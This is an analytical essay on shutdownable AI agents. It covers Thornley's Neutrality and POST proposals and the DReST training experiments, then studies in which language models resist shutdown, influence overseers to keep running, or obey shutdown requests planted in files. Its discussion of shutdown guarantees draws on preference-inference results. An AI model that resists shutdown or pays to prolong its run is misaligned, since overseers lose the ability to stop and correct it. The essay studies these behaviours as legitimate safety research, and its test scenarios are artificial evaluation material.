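More data could provide evidence against some versions of the liking for variety. Suppose the agent trades variety off against coins, measures variety by entropy, and values a perfectly even mix as much as ten coins. It would then choose Long-2 over Short-1 about 52% of the time, because the extra coin is worth a slight loss of variety. An agent that always put variety first would choose each option half the time, and an engineer could detect the difference with several thousand trials.

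All four agents satisfy POST as far as these choices go, because by Thornley's behavioural definition each of them lacks a preference between Short-1 and Long-1. One reason *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* gives for this definition is that it matches what we say about people. If someone chooses X over Y 60% of the time, we tend to think they lack a preference between the two. That seems reasonable for the agent with a gap, but much less so for the agent with two orderings. In every episode, that agent cares more about the length of its run than about any number of coins, although the length it prefers varies between episodes.

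### Experiments that separate the four

The four ascriptions make different predictions when the agent can pay to change the odds of a long run. Suppose it can allow shutdown or resist in one of two ways, each of which costs one coin whatever the length of the run.

| Option | Chance of a short run | Coins if short | Chance of a long run | Coins if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
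| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Even out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Allow also has the highest expected number of coins (1.1, against 0.9 for Resist and 0.5 for Even out), so an agent that resists isn't doing so to get more coins. The engineer offers Allow with one alternative at a time. Suppose that if the agent cares about length or variety at all, it cares enough to give up a coin.

| Ascription | Allow or Resist | Allow or Even out |
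|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | Always allows | Always allows |
| Habit that covers only runs of certain length | Always resists | Always evens out |
| Habit that also covers lotteries | Resists half the time | Evens out half the time |
| Liking for variety | Resists half the time | Always evens out |
| Two orderings | Resists half the time | Evens out half the time |

The prediction for the gap depends on ILPACS, the condition that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds of outcomes it has no preference between. An agent that has a gap but violates ILPACS could do almost anything here.

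How the agent with the habit behaves depends on what triggers the habit. Both lengths are possible whichever option it takes, so a habit of randomising between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long may not be triggered. The agent then acts on its preference for long runs and resists shutdown every time. That would be the worst result for the engineer, because the habit would have hidden the preference throughout training.

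The agent that likes variety chooses between Allow and Resist much as it chooses between short and long runs. It takes each half the time, which gives it an even chance of a long run. The option Even out gives it the same chance by itself, so the agent takes that option every time. If it expected nearly all its runs to be long, it would also give something up to be shut down sooner.

Two rows in the table are the same, but another experiment can tell them apart. Suppose the agent gets two chances in the same episode to pay for a longer run. An agent with two orderings keeps the one it drew until the episode ends, so it accepts both offers or neither. An agent that chooses at random each time accepts exactly one in half of all episodes.

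The original three choices therefore don't settle what the agent prefers, but further tests can help. The tests also matter directly for safety, because the ascriptions differ on how often the agent will resist shutdown. An engineer who saw only those three choices and assumed a gap could be wrong half the time, or every time.

### A pair that agrees throughout deployment

Other pairs of preference ascriptions make the same predictions about every choice a deployed agent faces. For example, the agent could be neutral+, meaning that it satisfies Neutrality+, or it could be an expected-utility maximiser that really is certain it can't affect when it is shut down.

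Thornley compares the neutral+ agent's behaviour to how you might act if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment. If that chance was small, you would still make long-term investments, but you wouldn't spend anything on staying alive.

The match is exact for the choices that Neutrality+ covers. Suppose the maximiser believes that each length *i* has a fixed probability *r*ᵢ above zero, whatever it does, and let *v*ᵢ be its utility function for runs of that length. It ranks each option X by

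Σ *r*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(Xᵢ).

An agent that follows Neutrality+ ranks options by Σ *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ). Another agent might rank them by Σ *r*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(Xᵢ). If each *u*ᵢ equals *r*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, the two sums are equal for each option, so both agents always make the same choice.

This works for any fixed probabilities, because changing the utilities can offset a change in the odds. Take the earlier choice between adding $1 to a user's account now and investing to add $3 later, which a neutral+ agent scores at 2 and 3. A maximiser that is certain that short and long runs are equally likely gives the two options expected utilities of 1 and 1.5. A maximiser that is certain that long runs are twice as likely as short ones, but values a dollar twice as much in a short run, gives them expected utilities of 4/3 and 2. All three agents invest, and they rank every other pair of options the same way.

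Thornley describes how an engineer could make an agent act as if one length were half as likely as another, by training it to treat an extra dollar at the first length like an extra 50 cents at the second. In some earlier proposals, the agent instead acts as if it were certain that it won't be shut down. Such an agent makes long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before they pay off, so an engineer could tell it apart from a neutral+ agent trained to give early shutdown more weight.

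Thornley thinks neutral+ agents can have accurate beliefs about shutdown instead of this false certainty, but it's hard to confirm this from their choices, even if those choices are bets.

Suppose a neutral+ agent knows that its run has a 99% chance of being short. Someone offers it a bet that adds $1.10 to the user's account if the run is long and takes away $1 if it is short. An ordinary maximiser with the same beliefs would refuse, because the bet loses about 98 cents on average. The neutral+ agent ignores the 99%, adds 1.10 to −1, and accepts because the total is above zero. A maximiser that is certain the two lengths are equally likely would also accept.

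If a neutral+ agent's bets about the length of its own run determined what it believes about that length, it would believe in the fixed odds. Its accurate beliefs must therefore show up in some other way.

False beliefs might show up in an agent's bets about other agents. The engineer could ask the agent to bet on whether another agent in the same situation will run for longer if it disables its off switch. An agent that understands off switches will bet yes. An agent with a false belief about its own switch may bet no, if that belief has affected its other beliefs. Thornley warns that false beliefs could spread in this way under proposals that give them to agents on purpose. An agent that is certain shutdown is impossible might invent new laws of physics to explain why.

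But we can adjust the ascription to avoid this. Suppose the maximiser is wrong only about whether its own actions affect its shutdown. It agrees with the neutral+ agent about other agents and about what will happen in a run of each length. Then no bet in deployment distinguishes the two, because they calculate the same total for every option.

A false belief that affects nothing else may seem strange, and the agent's inner workings might give a reason to reject the idea that it has one. For example, an engineer might find that the network calculates how each action would change the chance of shutdown, and uses the result to make predictions for the user but not to choose between its own options. That would support the view that the agent's beliefs are accurate. In other cases, such evidence may be unavailable or mixed.

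### Complete preferences in deployment

The sweetening test doesn't separate this pair either because, as Thornley notes, neutral+ agents have complete preferences over the options they meet in deployment.

Suppose one option gives one coin if the run is short and two if it is long, while another gives the reverse. Both options make both lengths possible and score 3, so the neutral+ agent chooses between them at random. If the engineer adds a coin to one of the options at either length, the agent always takes that option. The agent is therefore indifferent between these two lotteries, by the same test that showed a gap between certain runs.

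An observer who saw only the deployed agent could describe it without mentioning preference gaps, as an agent with complete preferences and an odd belief about its off switch. Thornley says the gaps that engineers create in training still play a "vital but indirect role".

The training record gives a reason to prefer Thornley's description. An agent certain that it can't affect how long it runs couldn't make sense of a choice between Short-1 and Long-2. But this counts against the other description only if the agent kept the same beliefs and preferences after training. Someone could claim that it acquired the false certainty later, as it learned to deal with lotteries.

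### Why simplicity doesn't pick one description

The habit of randomising seemed easy to test, because an agent with that habit should sometimes or always resist shutdown. Suppose the engineer runs the experiment and the agent always allows shutdown. Someone who still thinks that the agent prefers long runs can say that the habit is broader than they first thought, and that training also taught the agent to refuse to give anything up for a long run. This explanation fits every choice that the gap fits.

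Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this kind of repair is always possible. They were writing about machines that try to work out what people want from what people do, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They represent behaviour as a policy, which gives the agent's action in every state. To explain a policy, they use two things:

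- a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state; and
- a planner, which turns reward functions into policies, and represents all of the agent's rationality and biases.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives.

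For an agent that always allows shutdown, their method gives at least three explanations:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner would allow shutdown whatever it valued.
- The agent values allowing shutdown, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent disvalues allowing shutdown, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The third explanation seems absurd because it describes an agent that wants to resist and always does the opposite of what it wants. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out by applying Occam's razor and choosing the simplest explanation. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function.

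Any compatible planner and reward function together determine the policy, so their description can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few simple instructions to the policy's description, so all three are close to the minimum length. A short instruction can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function. Any sensible explanation therefore has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which the agent wants the opposite.

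These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that makes any given explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than degenerate ones like these three, because they must specify exactly how biased a person is in each situation. Their argument is informal, and it may be weaker for a simple trained agent than for a person.

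The theorem doesn't apply to the disagreement between the original four ascriptions, because they predict different actions and therefore different policies. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which is the most the engineer's experiments could reveal.

The fact that different preferences can fit the same choices also does not directly undermine the dispositional view. All explanations compatible with a policy agree on what the agent does in every state the policy covers, including states in which somebody tries to shut it down. If the policy is to allow shutdown in those states, the agent allows it even if it is perversely acting against its own preferences.

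Armstrong and Mindermann are worried because their machine would work out a person's reward function and then try to maximise it. They cite an earlier result that, without some limit on what the reward function could be, any course of action might turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The shutdown engineer doesn't face this risk because she isn't trying to give the agent what it wants. The agent's wants would matter to her if something changed its planner but not its reward function, which is the possibility that worries people who hold the underlying-preference view.

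The theorem also leaves open whether there is a fact about what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that the observer can't identify, which suggests that there is such a fact but behaviour doesn't settle what it is. But their account of what makes an explanation reasonable appeals to human judgements about rationality, which vary between cultures and even within one person. That would fit just as well with there being no such fact. The proof uses only the policy and the complexity of the explanations, so it doesn't favour either view. It also leaves open whether other evidence could support one explanation over another. If a network calculated a value for each action and then took the action with the lowest value, that would be some reason to accept the perverse explanation.

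Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and how rationally they pursue it. The sweetening test relies on one such assumption, that indifference is transitive. Without it, the agent could be indifferent between Short-1 and each of the long runs while still preferring Long-2 to Long-1, and plain indifference would fit the three original choices after all.

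In practice, the engineer never knows the whole policy. She must predict from a limited number of tests what the agent will do in shutdown attempts she hasn't staged. Simplicity might still help with this, because the theorem is about choosing between explanations that agree on every action, not about predicting new actions from old ones. If the agent has refused to give anything up for a longer run in thousands of varied tests, she has some reason to expect it to refuse in the next one, whichever explanation of its refusals is correct.

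## Testing the behaviour and reading the results

Experimenters have not yet trained agents that consistently refuse to give something up for a longer run. Training can make agents choose at random between short and long runs, and language models trained this way become less likely to give something up for a long run. But in the main test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they still did so most of the time.

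### How the reward makes mixing pay

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues call their training method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld. In their main example, a run lasts four timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more, and the grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. When the agent collects a coin worth *c* in the *i*th run of the series, its reward is

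(*c*/*m*) × λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

where

- *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose;
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had this length; and
- *k* is the number of lengths available.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. If the agent had split its earlier runs evenly between the lengths, it would have used each length (*i* − 1)/*k* times. The power of λ rewards variety by lowering the reward when the agent picks a length it has used more often than that, and raising it when the agent picks one it has used less often.

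Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. The second run is worth about 0.95 if it repeats the length of the first and about 1.05 if it doesn't. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't tell which run it is in, so it can only choose a probability of taking the longer length. If it always collects the most it can at the length it chose, it earns about 19 over 64 runs by always choosing the same length, and can expect about 67 by choosing each length half the time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, a policy that maximises expected reward must choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at each.

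### What the first gridworlds rule out

The proof is about the best possible policy, and training might not find it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. They then calculated each agent's neutrality score, which is the entropy of its choices among lengths:

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0 and an agent that chooses evenly scores 1. The DReST agents averaged 0.9945, which is what an agent would score if it chose one length about 54% of the time. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, the score of an agent that takes the long run about 97% of the time.

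The DReST agents were nearly as useful as the ordinary agents, scoring 0.900 against 0.936 on a measure that compares what an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The measure ignores whatever an agent misses by choosing the short run. In this gridworld, a typical DReST agent takes the coin worth 2 in short runs and the coin worth 3 in long ones, so it averages about 2.5, while an ordinary agent gets nearly 3. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, because the agent would still sometimes choose the short run however many coins the long run offered. That is true when each option fixes the length of the run, but these experiments do not show whether neutral agents are useful in the choices that deployed agents face.

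Each of the four ascriptions in the last section predicts the half-and-half choice, so the high neutrality score doesn't distinguish between them. A test with unequal rewards comes closer to a sweetening test. One coin was always worth 1, and the experimenters varied the other from 0.01 to 100 and trained ten DReST agents at each value. They also stopped dividing by *m*, so a more valuable coin brought more reward. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. An agent scores 0.5 if it takes its less frequent option about 11% of the time, so even a coin worth ten times as much did not make the agents choose one length reliably.

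This looks like a preference gap, but each agent encountered only one coin value, so nobody improved an option for an agent that was already mixing. The agents could not have noticed such an improvement anyway, because they observe their own position, which coins remain on the grid and whether the button is there, but not the coins' values.

The lopsided test isn't evidence against the agents liking variety either. The reward trades variety against coins, and with a smaller λ the agents would mix over a wider range of coin values. An agent that liked variety more when λ was smaller would behave the same way.

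### One agent in many gridworlds

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on a varied set of gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
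| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones in unseen gridworlds, but less useful in the gridworlds used for training. Cullen and colleagues did not expect this. They suggest that choosing at random helps stop an agent from fitting its training set too closely.

Mere indifference is an unlikely explanation for these results. An indifferent agent would mix only where its best short run and its best long run were equally good. Because the coins vary in value, such ties should be rare, yet a single agent mixed across many gridworlds it had never seen.

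The mixing is less even than in the first experiments. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score 0.75. Thornley, Roman and colleagues argue that even moderately biased mixing makes Neutrality plausible, for much the same reason as in the ice cream example. An agent willing to give something up to change the odds could have picked a length without giving anything up. The gridworld experiments couldn't test this, because the agents chose only between runs whose length was certain.

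### When the order of the options matters

Cullen and colleagues also applied DReST to four language models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In one of the 2,048 training prompts, the model has to analyse a dataset for an economist. It can choose to be shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver work that scores 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 timesteps and deliver work that scores 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for varying its choice between the 5 and the 9 and for avoiding the other two. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the models with a reward that depended only on the score.

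An earlier version of the work, from April 2026, reported that a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a neutrality score of 0.966 after DReST training. In a test where it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with ordinary training. In October, Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier results, and they replaced those results.

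The order of the options could mislead an experimenter. Suppose a model always takes whichever length is listed first. If the experimenter shuffles the options, this model takes each length about half the time and gets a nearly perfect neutrality score, even though it never chooses at random. The score therefore doesn't show how the model would treat the odds of shutdown. A rate of 47% for influencing the overseer is similarly hard to interpret, because a model that picked at random would influence the overseer about as often.

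Whether an agent chooses "stochastically" depends partly on what counts as the same choice. The model that picks by position lacks a behavioural preference between the lengths if two prompts that differ only in order count as the same choice, but it has a firm preference each time if they count as different choices. The gridworld agents don't raise this problem, because they receive the same initial observation in every run of a series.

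In the new experiments, Cullen and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 500 test prompts, drawn from six kinds of task that were not in the training set. Four answers were sampled with the options in one order and four with them in another. After DReST training, the four models had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, while models given ordinary training scored at most 0.06. With only eight answers per prompt, even a model that chose each option with equal probability would average about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b, which scored 0.88, chose nearly as evenly as the test can detect.

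To check for order effects, the experimenters compared the score from four answers with the options in the same order to the score from four answers split between the two orders. The difference was at most 0.04 for the DReST models, except Granite, where it was 0.06. This rules out the possibility that the models simply pick by position, because most of the variation in their answers remains when the prompt stays the same.

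### Language models that can pay to keep running

Next, Cullen and colleagues gave the models the kind of choice that Neutrality is about. In one prompt, the model is writing a legal case brief. It has a 65% chance of a short run, in which the brief will score 3, and a 35% chance of a long run, in which the brief will score 9. If it spends time on a script to manage its running time, the chance of a long run rises to 75%, but the brief then scores only 1 in a short run and 7 in a long one. The script lowers the score by two points at each length but raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

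A neutral model would never write the script. The table shows the share of answers in which each model gave something up to make a long run more likely. In the low-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by no more than 0.6.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low gain, ordinary reward | Low gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
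| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The DReST models were trained only on runs whose length was certain, yet the training made all four less likely to give something up for a longer run when the length was uncertain. Cullen and colleagues take this as support for Thornley's prediction that agents trained to satisfy POST will tend towards Neutrality. The direction of the change supports the prediction, but the models still give something up at rates far above the zero that Neutrality requires. Gemma's result should worry an engineer most. Its neutrality score of 0.76 could easily lead her to conclude that the model has no preference about how long it runs. If she then used ILPACS to predict that it would never give something up for a longer run, she would be wrong 93% of the time.

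The experimenters considered whether DReST had merely made the models more random generally. Extra randomness would pull every rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why Qwen's rate in the low-gain test fell from 62.1% before any training to 44.6% after DReST. Granite's fall to 48.3% is weaker evidence because it ends only just below 50%. Cullen and colleagues also raised the untrained Qwen's sampling temperature to 1.6 to make it more random, and its rates moved by at most about two points. They concede that no temperature they tried made it mix lengths as much as DReST does. They designed the low-gain test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect where the gain was small, so the bigger drop in that test is not a separate confirmation.

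Further controls help to show why the models choose an option that scores lower at each length. When that option also had a lower expected score, the DReST models chose it in only 3% to 8% of answers. When it made an *early* shutdown more likely, they chose it in 0.1% to 2.4%.

These low rates count against several ascriptions, at least in versions where the model cares enough about length or variety to give up some of its score:

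- A model with a strong preference for long runs, hidden by a habit of mixing, should pay for a long run even when its expected score falls.
- A model that draws one of two orderings at random should pay for an early shutdown about half the time.
- A model that puts an even spread of lengths above everything else would write the script in the case-brief example about 38% of the time, because that gives it an even chance of a long run. It should pay about as often when its expected score falls, if the odds are similar.

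A preference gap combined with ILPACS doesn't fit either, since it predicts that the models would never pay in the main test.

A different version of the habit fits best. The model mostly aims for a high expected score, and a long run matters to it only as a way of getting one. DReST has trained it to mix lengths when they are certain, and this training partly carries over to cases where they are uncertain. That would explain why the models pay less often when there is less to gain, whereas a fully neutral model would ignore the size of the gain.

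Thornley could reply that ILPACS is a condition on competent agents, and that these are small models answering short prompts. Perhaps more capable agents, after more training, would stop accepting a loss to change the odds of outcomes they choose between at random. That may be right, but these models seem to understand the choices and to care about their expected score. When changing the odds of shutdown improved the score at one length and didn't reduce it at the other, the DReST models changed them in 95% to 100% of answers, as Neutrality requires. Accepting a loss to change the odds in the main test also produces better work on average, so ordinary training might reward it, as in the paperclip example.

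The wording of the prompts might also affect these rates. Each one includes an instruction to "consider what you actually want, rather than only working through the arithmetic". A deployed agent with a job to finish might get the opposite encouragement.

### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether widely used language models stop when told to. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. If the model still answered later problems, the experimenters counted it as resisting. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95%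 of runs.

Nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When they were told to, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A resistance rate of around 90% fits equally well with a model that wants to keep running and one that thinks its user wants all the problems solved and treats the shutdown script as an obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to distinguish these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep requesting problems, and the resistance disappeared.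 It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

That second change should have made a model that wanted to survive more determined to resist, so this result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive. The result favours the explanation that the models had misunderstood what their users wanted. But they may also have behaved well because they recognised a test, or because being given a reason of any kind made the request seem more serious.

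Thorstad concludes that these experiments give little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe. The task was harmless, the evidence came from one study of one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He adds that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the follow-up. But unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for Grok 4's behaviour, since it still resisted in two thirds of runs after the experimenters had said which instruction should take priority.

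The dispute matters because knowing why models resist shutdown helps an engineer predict how they will respond to untested wordings of the request. Without knowing the motive, she has only the resistance rate for each wording already tested. If models resist because they are trying to do what the user wants, she can expect low rates for any clear request. If they resist because they want to keep running, a well-worded request might lower the rate for a while, but she should expect resistance wherever a model finds a way round the wording.

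She does not need to settle what a model wants in any deep sense to make these predictions. "It resists when it thinks the user would rather have the task finished" describes what the model does under various conditions, and she can test it by changing those conditions. The explanation is useful because it covers cases beyond those in the experiment.

### Unfinished work and doubtful requests

More recent models do much better, at least when they can check who is asking. Biyani and colleagues also tested plain-text shutdown requests, with no tool for checking the operator's signature and no mention of a trusted operator. The table shows how often five of the seven models failed to comply on the command-line tasks.

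| Model | With the signature check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

A model that ignores an unsigned request may be doing the right thing. To see which models would stop for anyone, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. On these tasks, Grok had failed to comply with only 7.3% of unsigned requests and Gemini with only 4.0%. Those low rates suggest that operators can easily turn off both models, but before deploying either one, an engineer would also want to know that strangers can easily do the same.

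Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all the failures. In the sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the signature. Some of the models' stated reasons suggest a preference for finishing their work. When Kimi was warned that its token budget was nearly used up and told to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. On the software tasks, though, the models gave no reason for 52% of the failures.

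The models' responses to different requests are more informative. Biyani and colleagues used six versions of the request, and with the signature check available, the models complied most reliably when the request said that somebody had cancelled the task. In the sessions from real developers, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, against 2.7% of those that simply told them to stop. Cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it, but complying still ends the run. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist a cancellation as any other request, so the pattern is more consistent with models that care about completing their work than with models that care about staying on. The evidence is mixed, however, because without the signature check, the models complied best with a request from a human overseer.

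The effect of the request's timing varied by model. On the software tasks, DeepSeek's failures rose from 1.6% for requests near the start of a session to 6.1% for those near the end, when claims that the task was nearly finished were more common. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it described fewer of the requests as suspicious. The two models have different faults, although their overall failure rates on the command-line tasks are similar (8.5% for DeepSeek and 11.7% for Qwen). Training a model to abandon nearly finished work might help with DeepSeek, but would probably do little for Qwen, which mostly needs to learn to check the signature.

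## Arguing from dispositions alone

An engineer can work on faults like these without deciding what DeepSeek or Qwen wants. Thornley likewise writes of shutdown in general that "our sole interest is the agent's behavior". On the dispositional view, a shutdown guarantee is a claim only about how the agent is disposed to behave.

Let D be the set of situations the agent could meet in deployment. In each situation, some of the available actions count as resisting shutdown. The guarantee is that the agent would not take any such action in any situation in D.

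The engineer should describe each situation by what is outside the agent's mind, such as the messages it receives, the tools it has and the state of its off switch. If she included the agent's beliefs, she would have to discover them to know which situation it was in. Thornley's proof uses the agent's beliefs to work out which lotteries it faces, so beliefs may still appear in the argument for the guarantee, though not in the guarantee itself.

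"In no situation" is too strict for a language model that picks its words partly at random, because almost any output has some tiny probability. A practical guarantee would limit the total chance of resistance. If the engineer expects 10,000 shutdown requests and wants less than a one-in-a-million chance that the agent resists any of them, the average chance per request must be below about one in ten billion.

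The guarantee depends on people's preferences rather than the AI's. Thornley points out that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids being turned off early by manipulating the user, but not by satisfying the user. To tell these apart, we need to know what the user would object to.

### A dilemma about rival ascriptions

Suppose two ascriptions fit everything the engineer has observed. Either they predict different actions in some situation in D where shutdown is at stake, or they don't.

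Two ascriptions of preferences to an agent can imply different behavior in D, the set of situations the guarantee covers. For example, a preference gap and a hidden preference for long runs can lead to different predictions about whether the agent will give up a coin to resist shutdown. The engineer needs to know whether it will, and she can test this by putting the agent in that situation. Once she knows what the agent would do in every situation in D, she knows whether the guarantee is true, however many ascriptions still fit.

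If two ascriptions of preferences predict the same actions throughout D, the guarantee is either true under both or false under both. One such pair describes the agent as neutral+ and as a maximiser that is certain it can't affect its own shutdown. If the engineer learned which description was right, or that there was no fact about which was right, she would have no reason to change her claim.

This argument doesn't assume that preferences are just patterns of behaviour. Even if some hidden fact about the agent makes one of the two ascriptions true, that fact doesn't affect whether the agent resists shutdown in D.

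The argument requires D to include every situation that could arise. Two ascriptions might match in every situation the engineer thought of but differ on what the agent would do if someone gave it a new tool. A defender of the dispositional view would say that D should have included that situation, and might say the same about situations where the agent has reflected on its own choices. The argument is also only about shutdown. Two ascriptions that match on every shutdown choice may differ on whether the agent would lie about its work, which would matter for a different safety claim.

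### Preferences as patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers think that no such hidden fact exists. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, but nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Similarly, he thinks that in describing someone's beliefs and desires, we pick out a real pattern in her behaviour, which we can use to predict what she will do next.

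In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call this approach interpretationism. According to interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If this is right, an engineer who knew everything the agent would do would already have all the facts that could make it correct to ascribe a belief or desire to it, so the guarantee could not depend on any further fact about its preferences.

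Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a similar view for practical reasons. They say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They accept that several ascriptions may lead to the same predictions, with no fact about which one is right. Suppose you arrive at work and say you left your keycard at home. We know you will go home to look for it, but there may be no precise answer to whether you believe it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in your coat pocket.

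Dennett also allows that two ascriptions may make different predictions, each sometimes wrong, without any fact about which describes the agent's real beliefs and desires. This complicates the first half of the dilemma. Suppose each ascription correctly predicts 95 of the agent's last 100 choices, but they fail on different ones. The engineer can find out what the agent does wherever they disagree, but this may never show that either description is correct. That helps the dispositional view, because the agent's choices are what she needs to know. But when the ascriptions disagree about the next choice, she can't decide between them by asking what the agent really prefers.

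Representationalists reject interpretationism, holding that a belief or desire must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. On this view, two agents could behave identically in every situation and still have different preferences. That is a problem for interpretationism but not for the dilemma, since a difference that never affects behaviour can't make an agent resist shutdown.

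Whether language models have preferences at all is uncertain on both accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents provide striking new evidence of preferences, because they break tasks into parts, test their code and try again when a plan fails. But users set the agents' goals, each session typically starts with no memory of the last, and small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible response is that each session creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour in different contexts.

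An engineer who bases a guarantee on the model's preferences has to choose between these responses. If each session creates a new agent, a preference she finds in one session is weak evidence about the next. The dispositional guarantee avoids this choice because D covers every session, whether or not the same agent is present in all of them. But she still needs some reason to think that untested sessions will be like the ones she has tested.

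### From tested cases to untested ones

The dilemma concerns what would make the guarantee true. It doesn't give the engineer a way to know whether the guarantee is true, because D contains far more situations than she could test.

Suppose a tester stages 3,000 shutdown attempts in situations chosen at random from those that will arise in deployment, and the agent never resists. She can be 95% confident that it would resist in fewer than about one in a thousand such situations. If operators then make a million real attempts, nearly a thousand failures would be consistent with her result. To be confident from sampling alone that there will be no failures, she would need many times more tests than there will be real attempts. In practice, she also can't sample these situations at random, because nobody has a list of what will happen in deployment.

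An engineer who knew the agent's preferences would not have to rely on sampling alone. As the ice cream defence of ILPACS suggested, an agent that doesn't mind how long it runs has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, even in situations no one has tested.

Someone who holds the underlying-preference view could therefore accept the dilemma and still object to the dispositional view. The main difficulty for the dispositional view is that, even if the guarantee is only about behaviour, we might need to know the agent's preferences to have good reason to believe it.

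### Goals that agree in training

Preferences help with this problem only if the engineer can discover them, and the agent's behaviour in training may not settle what they are.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study this problem for agents that learn a goal, represented as a reward for each state of the world. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. One of their examples is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

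Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that no state the agent can reach from there appeared in training, so its behaviour in training doesn't constrain the rewards its goal gives those states. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states and collect their rewards each time, discounted by a factor γ per step.

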